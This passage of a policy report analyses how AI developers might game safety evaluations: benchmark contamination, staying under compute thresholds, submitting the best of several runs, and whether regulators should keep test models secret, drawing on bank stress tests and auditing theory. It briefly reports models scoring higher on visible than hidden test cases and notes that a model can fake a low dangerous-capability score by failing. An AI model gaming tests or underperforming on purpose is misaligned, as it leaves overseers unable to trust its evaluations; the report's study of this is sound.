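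The evidence that some models have trained on test questions is much stronger. Given one problem from HumanEval, a coding benchmark, Baidu's ERNIE-5.5-Flash-Base solved it and then wrote out the next four problems in order, with their official solutions and a spelling mistake from the original. Across many such prompts, it reproduced 96% of the benchmark. The researchers recalculated its scores on 20 benchmarks, giving no credit for leaked questions. Its average fell from 85.2 to 68.6, which took it from first to last among four models. Baidu could have trained the model on these questions by accident, because benchmark questions circulate widely online. But two of the other models lost less than two points, so it seems developers can largely avoid the problem if they try.

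*The Leaderboard Illusion* (Singh, Nan and colleagues, 2025) reports a controlled experiment on how much training towards a test can help, using data from Chatbot Arena, a leaderboard where members of the public compare anonymous answers from two models. When the researchers raised the share of Arena data in a model's training mix from zero to 70%, its win rate on a related test set rose from 23.5% to 49.9%. Some of that gain could be real improvement on the kinds of question Arena users ask, but the model probably did not become twice as good overall.

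A gap also appears when an AI system does the optimising itself. *OWE-Bench* (2026) gave fourteen models long engineering tasks with some test cases visible and others hidden. The models scored an average of 12.3 points higher on the visible cases than on the hidden ones, excluding two tasks whose visible cases came from a different domain by design. One model, Argon, scored 31.9 points higher.

Other benchmarks show much smaller effects. *GIM* (2026) compared public questions with private ones for 47 model configurations and found almost identical results, with a correlation of about 0.97 and no visibly inflated scores. The benchmark was new, so developers may have had little time to tune to it. In *MCP-Atlas* (2026), which tests how well models use software tools, most models did better on the public half, by up to 9.6 points, but one did slightly worse. The paper treats this as a reason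 to look closer, not as proof of contamination. The two halves may differ a little in difficulty.

Developers' conduct therefore varies a lot. These studies cover only tests of useful abilities, where developers want high scores. In a test of dangerous abilities, a developer that wants approval needs a low score. That may be easier to fake, because the model only has to fail.

### Moving outside the rule

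Training-compute thresholds, such as the EU's 10^25 operations and California's 10^26, are public and exact, so a developer can work out before training whether its model will exceed them.

A developer can avoid a rule that applies above 10^26 operations of training compute by stopping training just short of that number. It could also use a large model that it never releases to train a smaller one, and sell the smaller one. Or it could have the model do more computation while answering questions, which a limit on training compute does not count. The developer doesn't need to know the tests, or what would pass them, to do any of this.

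But a developer may train a model below the threshold without trying to avoid the rule. In December 2026 Jared Kaplan, Anthropic's chief science officer, wrote in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* that most Claude models released that year took less than 10^26 operations to train, including some that advanced the frontier. He credited better algorithms with most of the recent growth in capabilities. If each operation achieves more, dangerous abilities will appear below a fixed threshold even if nobody is trying to stay under it. Staying below 10^26 would also not exempt a company from European rules, since a model that took 5 × 10^25 operations would still be at five times the EU's threshold.

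Better evidence of avoidance would be an unusual number of models just below the threshold. Outsiders can't easily check for this, because companies seldom publish exact figures and, according to Kaplan, public estimates for Claude models have usually been too high. The motive may not matter much for safety, because a coverage rule fails if dangerous models fall below the threshold and go unexamined, whether developers deliberately stayed below it or became more efficient.

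A developer may also be able to avoid review by changing how it releases a model. Under the White House plan's exemption for open models, a company could do this by letting anyone download its model. That would be expensive for a company that makes its money by selling access, and it would leave the public with fewer safeguards than the closed version.

Singh, Rodemann and colleagues also show mathematically that under some rules, two models that would each fail can pass when combined into one product. China's two refusal limits, at least 95% of one set of questions and at most 5% of another, allow this. Suppose one model refuses 90% of the first set and none of the second, while another refuses 100% of the first and 8% of the second. Both fail, but if the developer sends half of all requests to each, the combined product refuses 95% of the first set and 4% of the second, and passes. The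 developer needs to know both limits to get the mixture right. A single limit on an average doesn't have this weakness, because two models that each average eight takeovers or more can't be mixed into a product that averages fewer than eight.

### Choosing which evidence to submit

If developers run the network test themselves and report one result, they can exploit its noise. The table still assumes that each network falls independently with the same probability, and also assumes that repeated runs are independent.

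| Average number of takeovers | Chance of passing in one run | Chance that the best of five runs passes |
|---|---|---|
| 4 | 96% | Over 99.9% |
| 7 | 60% | 99% |
| 9 | 29% | 82% |

A developer that can choose which of five runs to submit doesn't need a safety margin. It can submit a model that averages nine, above the threshold of eight, and still expect to pass. It doesn't even need to know the threshold, since it would submit its lowest count anyway.

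Something similar happened on Chatbot Arena. Singh, Nan and colleagues analysed two million comparisons involving 243 models and found that the organisers let a few companies test many versions privately and publish only the best score. Meta tested 27 versions before releasing Llama 4 in 2025. Several of the researchers worked at Cohere, a smaller competitor, so they had an interest in the complaint, which they disclosed. *The Benchmark Trap* (2026) quotes Yann LeCun, Meta's former chief AI scientist, as saying that the Llama 4 results "were fudged a little bit" and that the team used different models for different benchmarks.

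Drug trials show that companies don't always behave this way, even when the threshold is well known and the stakes are very high. A company seeking approval generally needs a statistically significant result, meaning a p-value below 0.05. The p-value is the probability of a result at least as strong as the one observed if the drug made no difference. *P-hacking in clinical trials and how incentives shape the distribution of results* (Adda, Decker and Ottaviani, 2020) covers 12,621 p-values for the main outcomes of 4,977 trials on the US public register. If companies were manipulating failed results to pass the threshold, the number of p-values should spike just below 0.05.

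They found no spike after excluding the sponsor Colgate Palmolive, which had reported a p-value of exactly 0.05 for 137 of its 150 results. They took these for a reporting error, but the values would have created a spike on their own. Earlier studies, by contrast, had found such spikes in academic journals in several fields. In *The Extent and Consequences of P-Hacking in Science*, Head, Holman and colleagues (2015) concluded that researchers across science massage their data to get significant results, although the effect on the overall conclusions is probably small.

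The drug data contain a suspicious pattern. In trials sponsored by industry, 45.7% of results were significant in phase II, the smaller early trials, and 70.6% in phase III, the large trials on which US regulators mainly rely. Part of this rise is innocent, because companies drop drugs that do badly in phase II. Adda and colleagues estimated the size of this effect by matching early trials to later ones of the same drug for the same condition. For the ten largest companies, it explained all but 3.4 percentage points of a 21.9-point rise, and the remainder could be chance. For smaller companies, 18.4 points of a 25.8-point rise remained unexplained. The number of phase III results from smaller companies also jumped at the 0.05 significance threshold, which suggests that some of these companies left failed results unreported.

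Adda and colleagues suggest that large companies have more reputation to lose, which would fit Carpenter and Ezell's point that drug companies need the regulator's good opinion. This is somewhat encouraging, because leading AI developers are also large and would apply repeatedly. But a phase III trial takes years and the public register makes it hard to hide, whereas a developer could run the network test five times and delete four of the results. The obvious remedy is to control the reporting. Singh, Nan and colleagues want Chatbot Arena to publish every score permanently and to limit how many versions a company can test at once, perhaps to three.

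### Gaming or compliance?

Banks have had a similar argument with the US Federal Reserve, which tests whether they could survive a crisis and has been reluctant to publish its models in full. In *A Case for Full Model, Scenario and Results Transparency*, Guynn (2019) objects that "gaming" is a loaded word for what is often plain compliance. Guynn, who heads the financial institutions group at the law firm Davis Polk, gives the example of a road with a speed limit of 75 and asks whether drivers who average 74.9, or even 79.9, are gaming the limit or obeying it. By the same reasoning, a developer that stops at seven takeovers is complying with the threshold.

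The comparison works because speed is closely tied to danger. A driver who stays at 74.9 the whole way is about as safe as the limit was meant to make them. The European carmakers were more like a driver who brakes for the speed camera and then speeds up again. Stopping at seven counts as compliance only if the forty simulated networks are similar enough to real ones that a model that takes over few of them would also take over few real ones.

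An AI test can miss much of what matters even when nobody games it. For METR's *Many SWE-bench passing PRs would not be merged into main* (2026), software maintainers reviewed code changes that AI models had written for a popular benchmark, and they would have rejected many that passed its automated tests. A developer that worked honestly towards that benchmark would still not be aiming for exactly what its customers want, and the difference would matter more the harder it pushed to raise its score.

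Guynn accepts part of this. He finds the Federal Reserve's narrower worry, that banks could change their test results without changing the risks they face, more persuasive. He would keep the details of one simulated market shock secret until banks could no longer prepare for it. Otherwise he would publish the models and penalise specific forms of manipulation with worse supervisory ratings, enforcement actions or fines.

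Penalties should work fairly well against selective reporting, because the regulator can require developers to log every run and treat a missing log as a clear breach. They are weaker against optimising for the test, because the regulator has to define the offence and then detect it. Europe's testing rules left it unclear whether carmakers could modify cars for the test, and it took years of fuel records to show how large the effect was. An AI regulator could compare a model's results on familiar and unfamiliar tasks, but *MCP-Atlas* cautions that a gap can have innocent causes. The regulator also couldn't count on real-world data to settle the question, because the disasters it most wants to prevent are too rare to provide data comparable to those fuel records.

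## What does secrecy cost, and what have bank stress tests shown?

Keeping a threshold secret stops developers from designing systems to only just meet it, but it also leaves developers who aren't trying to game it guessing at what will pass.

### Guessing at a limit

Many laws set vague limits, such as a duty to take "reasonable" care, and a firm finds out where a court puts the limit only after it has acted. Calfee and Craswell (1985) show in *Incentives to Comply with Uncertain Legal Standards* that, roughly, a little of this uncertainty makes a firm more careful than the law intends, while a great deal can make it less careful.

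A variant of the network example shows why. Suppose there is no regulator, but a court fines a developer $60 million if its model takes over more of the forty simulated networks than the court thinks reasonable. Looser restrictions attract customers but also lead to more takeovers. The developer earns $10 million for each takeover up to eight and nothing for further ones, and it keeps this revenue even if it is fined. The table gives its expected profit in millions of dollars.

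| Takeovers the developer chooses | Limit is certainly 4 | Limit is 3, 4 or 5, equally likely | Limit is any number from 0 to 8, equally likely |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 30 | **30** | 10 |
| 4 | **40** | 20 | 13 |
| 5 | −10 | 10 | 17 |
| 8 | 20 | 20 | **27** |

The limit averages four takeovers in every column, but the developer's best choice is four in the first column, three in the middle one and eight in the last. In the middle column, going from four takeovers to three removes a one-in-three chance of the fine. That saves $20 million on average and costs $10 million in revenue, so the developer over-complies. In the last column, each takeover given up removes only a one-in-nine chance of the fine. That saves less than $7 million on average and still costs $10 million, so the developer chooses eight and pays the fine eight times out of nine.

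Calfee and Craswell's general version lets the fine equal the whole harm, L(x), where x is the level of risk the firm chooses. F(x) is the chance that x turns out to be over the limit, and a prime marks a rate of change. At the socially best level, x\*, the firm has a reason to cut risk further if

F′(x\*) L(x\*) > [1 − F(x\*)] L′(x\*).

The left side is what the firm saves because a small cut in risk makes it less likely to be liable at all. The right side is the extra harm from a little more risk, multiplied by the chance that the firm won't have to pay for it. When the firm is nearly sure where the limit is, F rises steeply there, so the left side is large.

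Over-compliance comes from the jump in the penalty at the limit. Calfee and Craswell find that firms never over-comply if a firm just over the limit pays only for the harm beyond it. A veto always has such a jump, and it also takes away the revenue a fined firm would keep. If exceeding the limit means a refusal that costs the developer all its revenue and another $30 million in delay, its best choice in the last column is three takeovers instead of eight. So a secret threshold for approval should mostly produce too much caution. Under-compliance is a bigger danger when a government recalls models after release, as the US did with Fable 5, because the developer keeps what it has already earned.

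### A regulator with a secret model

Banks face this kind of guessing in stress tests, in which a regulator uses its own statistical models to estimate how much each bank would lose in an imagined recession. In *Model Secrecy and Stress Tests*, Leitner and Williams (2020) ask whether the regulator should show banks those models before the test.

In their theory, a bank chooses between a safe investment and a risky one. The bank knows what the risky investment would be worth in a crisis, while the regulator has only its model's estimate, which can be wrong. The bank prefers the risky investment whatever its crisis value, because other people would bear part of the loss. The regulator prefers it only if the crisis value is high enough.

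The regulator first commits publicly to a pass mark and to a rule for what it will reveal about its estimate. The bank then learns whatever the rule allows and chooses a safe or a risky investment. A safe investment always passes, and a risky one passes if the estimate is above the pass mark. A bank that fails must switch to the safe investment and bears a cost, such as a fall in its share price. The bank always knows the pass mark in this model, but it may not know the regulator's estimate, in which case it can't be sure that a risky investment will pass.

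Some invented numbers make the trade-off concrete. Banks are considering 300 risky investments, of which 100 are weak, 100 fair and 100 strong. Each weak one that goes ahead costs society $8 million, each fair one gains it $4 million and each strong one gains it $8 million. A bank earns $10 million from any investment that passes. The regulator's model gives each investment a low, middle or high reading:

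| | Low | Middle | High |
|---|---|---|---|
| Weak | 70% | 10% | 20% |
| Fair | 30% | 20% | 50% |
| Strong | 5% | 15% | 80% |

A hard test passes only high readings. An easier test also passes middle ones.

If the regulator publishes its model, banks can work out the readings themselves and go ahead with every investment that will pass. Under the hard test, this includes 20 investments that the banks know are weak. This gaming reduces society's total gain to $680 million.

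If the model is secret and failing costs a bank $15 million, the bank goes ahead only when it has at least a 60% chance of passing. At 60%, the expected gain of $6 million equals the expected loss. Under the hard test, only strong investments have that good a chance, so banks drop the weak ones and also the fair ones, half of which would have passed. Society gains $640 million, less than if the regulator had published the model.

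The regulator can fix this by making the test easier. Fair investments then have a 70% chance of passing, so banks make them, while weak ones have a 30% chance and banks still avoid them. Society gains $1,040 million. If the regulator published its model and used the same easier test, the gain would be $800 million, because 30 weak investments would pass.

Leitner and Williams prove that, in their model, a regulator that can set the pass mark freely always does better with complete secrecy than with complete disclosure. Secrecy deters bad investments, and a lower pass mark restores the good ones that secrecy would also deter.

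### When some disclosure is best

The regulator can also reveal part of what it knows, which helps when failing costs banks little. If failure costs a bank only $3 million, it will invest even with a 23% chance of passing, so the easier test no longer deters weak investments. The hard test deters them, but it also rejects many good ones. The table shows society's total gain, in millions of dollars, under each policy.

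| Policy | Failure costs a bank $15 million | Failure costs a bank $3 million |
|---|---|---|
| Published model, hard test | 680 | 680 |
| Published model, easier test | 800 | 800 |
| Secret model, hard test | 640 | 840 |
| Secret model, easier test | **1,040** | 800 |
| Cutoff rule, easier test | 800 | 880 |
| Single-peaked rule, easier test | 960 | **960** |

Under a cutoff rule, the regulator tells a bank only whether its reading is above some point, in this case whether it is "high" or "not high". A bank that hears "high" is sure to pass, so it goes ahead even with a weak investment. If the reading is not high, a weak investment's chance of passing falls to one in eight, so the bank drops it. Banks with fair and strong investments still go ahead. Compared with secrecy and a hard test, the cutoff rule lets in 20 more weak investments, but also 35 more good ones that had middle readings.

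The single-peaked rule does better still. The regulator announces a middle reading when it sees one, and otherwise says only that the reading is either high or low. A bank with a weak investment that hears "high or low" has a 22% chance of passing, just under the 23% it needs, so it stays out. Banks are therefore boldest after a middle reading and more careful after a high or low one. With more possible readings, the regulator would group very high ones with very low ones, and fairly high ones with fairly low ones. The rule works in this example only because the bank's chance of passing falls slightly short of what it needs, and few regulators would want to defend such an announcement in public.

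Leitner and Williams (2023) write in *Model Secrecy and Stress Tests*, the published version of their paper, that some disclosure may be best when banks have a large appetite for risk or when capital shortfalls are not very costly. If a weak investment cost society $80 million instead of $8 million, publishing the model would lose at least $760 million. If failure cost a bank $15 million, secrecy with the easier test would still gain $1,040 million, because no weak investment would go ahead.

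The partial rules work only if the regulator keeps its promise about what it will reveal. Under the cutoff rule, a regulator that sees a high reading would rather say "not high", because banks with weak investments would then stay out. Once banks expected this, they would stop believing the message. Leitner and Williams think such a commitment is reasonable for an annual test. Matsuno's model, mentioned at the start, doesn't assume one. Complete secrecy demands less of the regulator, and Leitner and Williams find that it beats complete disclosure even when the regulator can't commit to a pass mark.

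Secrecy is harder to justify when very different banks face the same pass mark. Suppose half of them don't mind failing and the other half would do anything to avoid it. With a secret model and the easier test, the first half go ahead with everything and the second half with nothing, and society gains $400 million. Publishing the model would raise the gain to $800 million, because no bank would have to guess. An early draft of *Model Secrecy and Stress Tests* (Leitner and Williams, 2017) put more weight on this objection and presented the paper as a challenge to the conventional wisdom that models should stay secret. The objection applies to AI too, since a refusal that a large technology company could absorb might ruin a company with a single product.

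### The Federal Reserve's record

The US Federal Reserve first ran a stress test in 2009, during the financial crisis. It tested 19 large institutions and told 10 of them to raise a total of $75 billion. From 2011 it could also effectively veto a bank's plan to pay money out to shareholders. Michael Barr, who worked on the first test at the Treasury and is now a governor of the Federal Reserve, recounts this history in *Preserving the Dynamism and Credibility of Stress Testing* (2025).

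The tests were never entirely secret. The Federal Reserve published the 2009 scenario, including the assumed fall in house prices, along with its basic method and each bank's result. It withheld the details of the models that estimate losses under a scenario. Until 2018 it described them only broadly, according to Duke University's *Model Secrecy and Stress Tests* (2020). From 2019 it gave more information about certain equations and the most important variables, and showed how the models would treat some hypothetical loan portfolios.

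In 2020 the Federal Reserve replaced its veto with a capital requirement that varies with each bank's test result. Capital is mainly shareholders' money, which absorbs losses before depositors and other creditors lose anything. Each bank must hold extra capital equal to the fall in its capital ratio during the test plus a year of planned dividends, with a minimum of 2.5% of its risk-weighted assets. A slightly worse result now raises the requirement slightly instead of leading to a refusal, which reduces the jump that causes over-compliance in Calfee and Craswell's theory.

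Banking associations sued the Federal Reserve in December 2024, arguing that the public should be able to comment on the models and scenarios. The Federal Reserve announced that month that it would open both to comment, and it published a proposal in October 2025. According to *Proposals to enhance the transparency and public accountability*, a staff memo by Aiken, Williams and colleagues (2025), the new documents would include the models' equations, variables, coefficients and limitations, and the alternatives staff had considered. The Federal Reserve would also ask for comments before making any change that could move one bank's projected capital ratio by 0.2 percentage points or the average by 0.1.

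In February 2026 the board froze banks' extra capital requirements until 2027 so that it could first take comments on the models into account. Barr (2026) dissented in *Statements on Stress Test Capital Buffer Extension and Final 2026 Stress Test*, saying the freeze showed that the comment process was already making the tests stagnate, as he had predicted.

*Fed finalizes stress test reforms, takes comment on scenarios* (Campbell, 2026) reports that the board adopted the reforms on September 30, 2026, by six votes to one. Barr voted against them. The final rules largely follow the proposal, according to *美联储6比1投票通过压力测试改革* (鲍), an article on the Chinese financial news site Wallstreetcn. From 2028, each bank's requirement will depend on the average of its last two test results. The Federal Reserve expects the changes to halve the year-to-year swings in requirements without materially changing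 their overall level.

### The argument over the models

Daniel Tarullo, then the Federal Reserve governor in charge of bank supervision, argued for secrecy in a 2016 speech that Leitner and Williams quote. He said that under full disclosure, banks would shape their portfolios around the model and take risks in the areas it measured badly. In 2017 he added that if the Federal Reserve published its models, it would have to raise capital requirements substantially. Leitner and Williams think this is only partly right. In the example with a $3 million cost of failure, the hard test is best if the model is secret, but publishing the model makes the easier test best.

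In *Statement on Proposals to Enhance the Transparency and Public Accountability*, Barr (2025) also argued that public comments will push requirements down over time, because banks will complain about the parts of a model that are too harsh and keep quiet about the parts that are too lenient. Barr warned that banks may neglect their own risk models, and that they may all buy the assets the official model favors and so get into trouble together. Barr also objected that the Federal Reserve can't take the details back if disclosure turns out to be a mistake. Barr's September speech compared publishing everything to handing out the exam questions in advance. It also cited the official stress tests of the mortgage companies Fannie Mae and Freddie Mac, which became formulaic before 2008 and missed the growing risks.

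The banks say that even careful preparation could end in an unexpected and costly failure. In a joint statement quoted in the Wallstreetcn article, their associations argued that public comment makes the tests more accurate and lets banks plan their capital more prudently. Guynn's argument that gaming is often just compliance also supports disclosure. The staff memo adds that, with disclosure, investors could judge banks better and outside experts could find errors. It also concedes two of Barr's points: disclosure could lead everyone to rely on the same model, and it could delay changes while risks build up.

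Much of the disagreement is about over-compliance. Large banks complained that because the old tests were so unpredictable, they paid out less to shareholders and held more capital than they otherwise would have. Barr worries that predictable tests will lead banks to shrink the cushion they hold above the requirement. Both sides expect secrecy to make banks hold more capital. The banks consider this wasteful because the money could support more lending, while Barr sees it as protection in a crisis that the test did not cover. But if the cushion is valuable, the regulator could require it openly. Barr proposes something like this. He would set capital requirements by a public rule, raise them to make up the difference, and keep the stress test as a separate exercise whose models could stay secret.

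### What the evidence shows

The best evidence of gaming comes from a period when the models were still largely secret. In the late 2010s, Barr says, some banks bought cheap short-term contracts that would pay out in a deep recession like the one in the test. The contracts cut some banks' projected losses by billions of dollars but gave little real protection, because renewing them would have become prohibitively expensive once a recession began. Supervisors eventually dealt with the practice. Keeping the models secret was not enough to prevent it, because banks knew roughly what the scenario would be.

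Nobody seems to have measured how much more gaming full disclosure would cause. Barr notes that the 2025 proposal acknowledged gaming would increase but did not try to estimate the effect on capital. His own figure of about $115 billion is the extra capital that banks would appear to have after a test if the Federal Reserve adopted three of the revised models it proposed at the same time. It doesn't measure the effect of disclosure, since even a secret model can be too lenient. The Federal Reserve's staff expected the whole package to leave capital requirements about the same.

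There is also little direct evidence that secrecy deters useful lending. Leitner and Williams cite studies finding that stress tests affect how much banks lend and to whom, but these don't separate the effect of secrecy from that of being tested. The closest evidence is a 2016 study by Gissler, Oldfather and Ruffino, which suggests that banks made fewer mortgage loans while they were uncertain about a new mortgage rule. That fits the theory, but the banks were uncertain because the government had not yet settled the rule, rather than because it was keeping a model secret.

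Large banks' main capital ratio has risen from roughly 5% to 12% or more since the financial crisis. Barr partly credits stress tests, which seems right, since the first one forced banks to raise money. But the rise doesn't show that the models had to be secret, because regulators tightened other capital rules over the same years.

All 22 banks that the Federal Reserve tested in 2025 passed, meaning its models projected that each had enough capital to get through the hypothetical recession in the test. This doesn't show whether secrecy was working. The banks may have been sound, the test may have been easy, or banks may have learned over the years how to do well on it. They may also have been holding more capital than they needed for fear of failing.

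In the invented example, pass rates are a poor guide to how much a test benefits society. When failure costs a bank $15 million and the model is secret, 80% of the investments that banks submit pass the hard test and 82.5% pass the easier one, but society gains $400 million more from the easier test. The extra gain comes from fair investments that banks don't submit under the hard test, so its pass rate doesn't include them. If the regulator publishes its model, everything that banks submit passes, including weak investments.

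The 2026 results are just as hard to interpret, even though the Federal Reserve had published its models beforehand. Banks' combined capital ratio fell by only 1.6 percentage points in the imagined recession, according to the Federal Reserve (2026). Campbell (2026) notes in *Banks ace stress test, but no capital changes at stake* that this was the smallest fall since the 2020 reform. Gaming might explain some of this, but Barr had already described the proposed scenario as mild compared with earlier ones, and the Federal Reserve (2026) made few changes to it. Large banks then paid out a record amount to shareholders, which is consistent with Barr's worry about shrinking cushions, but a profitable year could have had the same effect.

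### Banks are easier to test

The Federal Reserve has much better information than an AI regulator would. Large banks report their loans and investments on standard forms, in such detail that dropping one set of supporting documents will save each affected bank more than 10,000 pages on average. Staff can estimate losses in the next recession from records of how often different kinds of borrowers stopped paying in past ones. Each bank's result is a capital ratio, which means much the same thing at every bank.

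An AI regulator has no comparable record of past losses, and new models may have abilities that last year's test did not cover.

This matters for the main remedy in Leitner and Williams's theory, which is to keep the model secret and make the test easier. To choose the right pass mark, the regulator has to know how often good and bad investments would pass and how much a bank minds failing. In the example, the easier test gains $1,040 million if failure costs a bank $15 million. If the regulator is wrong and failure costs only $3 million, the same test lets in 30 weak investments and gains only $800 million. An AI regulator would be guessing at all of these numbers, and could easily pick a test that still deters useful models or no longer deters dangerous ones.

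The theory also assumes that banks know which of their investments are weak, which is why secrecy deters weak investments more than strong ones. A developer may not know how dangerous its model is, especially if the danger is new. It would then expect the same chance of refusal for a dangerous model as for a safe one, so a secret test would discourage it from submitting either.

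## How can a vague message beat both silence and precision?

In the network example, the regulator's standard is four takeovers and its tolerance is three, so a developer that hears the standard submits at seven, the most that would pass. Suppose the regulator says instead that its standard is from two to six. If the developer thinks these five numbers equally likely, and earns more the more takeovers it submits at, its best choice is five. Five would pass even if the standard were two. Six would fail in that case, and the risk outweighs what the developer would earn from the extra takeover. The regulator has said nothing false, and it gets a model one takeover above its standard instead of three.

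Strategic vagueness means telling the developer a range that contains the standard, chosen to guide the developer without revealing the most that would pass. Matsuno works out when this helps and how wide the range should be. The regulator doesn't commit in advance to what it will reveal. It can be vague or silent, but it can't say anything false.

Matsuno's paper is about an auditor, who can refuse to sign off on a company's accounts but can't write them. The paper suggests other applications, but AI is not among them. The application to AI is this report's own, and it holds only as far as an AI regulator resembles an auditor.

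### Silence, precision and ranges

The regulator first learns X, its standard for this release. The developer knows how likely each value of X is, but not which one is true. The regulator sends the developer a message. The developer then chooses r, the risk level at which it asks to release, and the regulator approves or vetoes the request.

If the regulator approves, it loses (r − X)², so a submission two units from the standard is four times as bad as a submission one unit away. If it vetoes, it loses π², whatever the submission was. It therefore approves exactly when |r − X| ≤ π, which makes π its tolerance. The more a veto costs the regulator, the larger π is. The developer earns r if it gets approval and nothing if it doesn't, so it chooses r to maximise

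r × Pr(|r − X| ≤ π, given the message).

In Matsuno's main example, X is equally likely to be anywhere from 1 to 9, and π is 1.

If the regulator says nothing, every submission from 2 to 8 has the same one-in-four chance of passing, because each one passes if X is within one unit of it. The developer therefore submits at 8, the highest of these. The regulator vetoes whenever X is below 7, which happens three times in four, and its average loss is 5/6.

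If the regulator announces X exactly, the developer submits at X + 1. The regulator approves, but it loses 1 every time, as much as it would have lost from a veto, so announcing X exactly is worse for it than saying nothing.

Now suppose the regulator says only whether X is between 1 and 2, between 2 and 5, or between 5 and 9. The developer submits at 2, 4 or 8 respectively. It still sometimes overreaches after the two wider messages, but the regulator's loss falls to 7/12. If the regulator instead uses five equal ranges, each 1.6 wide, the developer submits one unit above the bottom of whichever range it hears, every submission passes, and the loss falls to 19/75, or about 0.25.

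| What the regulator says | Developer submits at | Share that passes | Regulator's average loss | Developer's average earnings |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 8 | 25% | 0.83 | 2 |
| The exact standard | X + 1 | 100% | 1 | 6 |
| 1–2, 2–5 or 5–9 | 2, 4 or 8 | 62.5% | 0.58 | 3.25 |
| One of five equal ranges | 2, 3.6, 5.2, 6.8 or 8.4 | 100% | **0.25** | 5.2 |

The developer also does much better with five ranges than with silence. It would prefer to know the exact standard, but only because it could then release with 0.8 more units of risk on average. It passes every time with either the ranges or the exact standard.

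A regulator that can only be exact or silent could make its silence informative by announcing X only when it is above 5, so that the developer would take silence as a reason to aim lower. This doesn't help in this example, because the regulator still suffers the full loss of 1 for every standard it announces. It helps a little if X follows a bell curve. With a mean and standard deviation of 1, announcing only standards above about 2.61 reduces the loss from 0.62 to 0.59. Matsuno (2025), in *Supplementary Material for The Gatekeeping Expert's Dilemma*, proves that the best policy of this kind announces only the most lenient standards, if any. The developer can then infer from silence that the standard is not one of these, and becomes more careful.

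### How wide should a range be?

Take a range that starts at a and has width Δ, with every value in it equally likely. As long as the range is no wider than 2π, the developer can be certain of approval by submitting at a + π. Matsuno calls this the safe option. If the developer takes it, the regulator's average loss is

π² − πΔ + Δ²/3 = (π − Δ/2)² + Δ²/12.

The loss on the right-hand side has two parts. The first, (π − Δ/2)², comes from how far the submission exceeds the standard on average. Widening the range reduces this, because the developer has to allow for the strictest standard in the range while the average standard moves up. The second, Δ²/12, is the variance of the standard within the range, which grows with the width because one submission has to suit a wider spread of standards.

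The loss is lowest where its derivative, −π + 2Δ/3, is zero, which gives an ideal width of 1.5π. At that width the loss is π²/4, a quarter of the loss from a veto or from exact disclosure. Even then, the developer exceeds the standard by a quarter of the tolerance on average. In the network test, the tolerance is three and the ideal width is 4.5 takeovers, so "two to six" was about right.

Ranges of exactly 1.5 don't fit into the span from 1 to 9. Five ranges of 1.6 come closer to the ideal than six of 1.33, so five is best. More generally, if W is the distance between the lowest and highest possible standards, and equal ranges are best, Matsuno shows that the regulator should use

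[3π + 2W + √(9π² + 4W²)] / 6π

ranges, rounded down. In the example this is 5.88, which rounds down to five.

### When the developer gambles

The developer doesn't have to play safe. After hearing that X is between a and b, it could submit above a + π and accept a refusal if X turns out to be near the bottom of the range. Its chance of passing would be (b + π − r)/(b − a), and the best such gamble is r = (b + π)/2. The developer plays safe if this is no higher than a + π, which means that

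a ≥ (b − π)/2, or equivalently b − a ≤ a + π.

Matsuno calls this the no-gambling constraint. The second version is easier to interpret because it limits the width of the range to the height of the safe submission. If the developer raises its submission slightly, it earns slightly more if it passes but takes on a small chance of losing everything, which is a bigger loss when the safe submission is higher.

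A developer that hears "5 to 6.5" can get 6 for certain and won't risk it for a little more. If it hears "0 to 1.5", it can get only 1 for certain, so it does better by submitting at 1.25 with a five-in-six chance of passing. The regulator can therefore be vaguer when its standard is lenient than when it is strict.

Matsuno gives an example in which X is between 0 and 6 and π is 1. Four ranges of 1.5 would be ideal, but the lowest would encourage gambling. The regulator does best by shortening that range to 0–1 and dividing the rest into three ranges of 1.67 each. Its loss is then 0.27, slightly above the ideal of 0.25.

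An AI regulator would thus have to give the most precise guidance on the models for which it accepts the least risk. The precision required depends on how much a refusal harms the developer. Matsuno assumes that a refused applicant gets nothing. If the applicant also suffered a loss c from delay or bad publicity, the constraint would become b − a ≤ a + π + c, and the regulator could be vaguer.

### Why every submission passes

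Matsuno proves that the best set of ranges also maximizes the chance of approval. If a message sometimes leads to a refusal, the regulator can do better by splitting its range in two.

After the message "5 to 9", the developer submits at 8 and fails if X is below 7. The regulator can avoid this failure by splitting the range and saying either "5 to 7" or "7 to 9". After "7 to 9", the developer still submits at 8 and passes. After "5 to 7", it submits at 6 and also passes. If the regulator also splits "2 to 5" at 3, it has five ranges, every submission passes, and its loss falls from 7/12 to 1/3. Making the five ranges equal reduces the loss to 0.25. Splitting works because the developer's temptation to gamble depends on the top of the range, which stays the same when the regulator cuts off the bottom.

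The only exception is a standard so strict that the regulator would refuse even a submission of zero. The regulator can use one message for all such standards, which amounts to telling the developer not to apply.

Auditors approve the accounts of more than 99% of US public companies, and Matsuno suggests that vague guidance may be part of the reason. It might be, but a high pass rate is as hard to interpret here as in the stress tests. In the example, exact disclosure also leads to approval every time, but with about four times the loss that vague guidance produces.

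The regulator has no reason to depart from its ranges. Suppose its standard is 4 and the developer expects to hear "2.6 to 4.2". The regulator would like a slightly higher submission than the 3.6 this produces, so it might try "3 to 5". But if the developer interprets any unexpected message as hopefully as it can, it will assume that X is 5 and submit at 6, which the regulator will refuse. No other unexpected range would work better, because a true range has to include 4, so the most hopeful reading is at least 4 and the submission is at least 5.

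This argument depends on what the developer expects to hear. If it expected silence and interpreted any message as hopefully as it interpreted silence, the regulator would have no reason to speak. Matsuno considers that outcome less plausible because, if silence would force a regulator to veto, it could instead name a range that only regulators in its position would gain from naming, and the developer should then believe it. A new AI regulator could simplify this by publishing its list of ranges in advance, like a set of grades, and telling each applicant which one applies.

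### A stricter regulator may reveal less

A stricter regulator usually has to be more precise. If its tolerance, π, falls from 1 to 0.5 in the main example, the best number of ranges rises from five to eleven.

The opposite can happen when the developer is inclined to gamble. Suppose X is between 0 and 9. With a tolerance of 2.5, the best ranges are 0–2.5, 2.5–5.75 and 5.75–9. If the tolerance falls to 2.3, the developer's safe submission in the lowest range falls too, so the regulator has to shorten that range to 0–2.3, and the other two widen to 3.35 each. Matsuno measures information by how much of the variance in X the message removes on average. By this measure, the stricter regulator reveals slightly less, 88.0% instead of 88.4%, because it says more about strict standards but less about lenient ones.

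The difference is tiny, but CLS Blue Sky Blog's *How Strategic Vagueness Helps Gatekeepers Offer Guidance Without Being Gamed*, Matsuno's summary of the paper for lawyers, warns that making gatekeepers more independent could reduce the guidance they give. This seems a poor reason to keep an AI regulator lenient. At the ideal width, the developer exceeds the standard by a quarter of the tolerance, so a stricter regulator gets submissions closer to what it wants even if it gives slightly less guidance.

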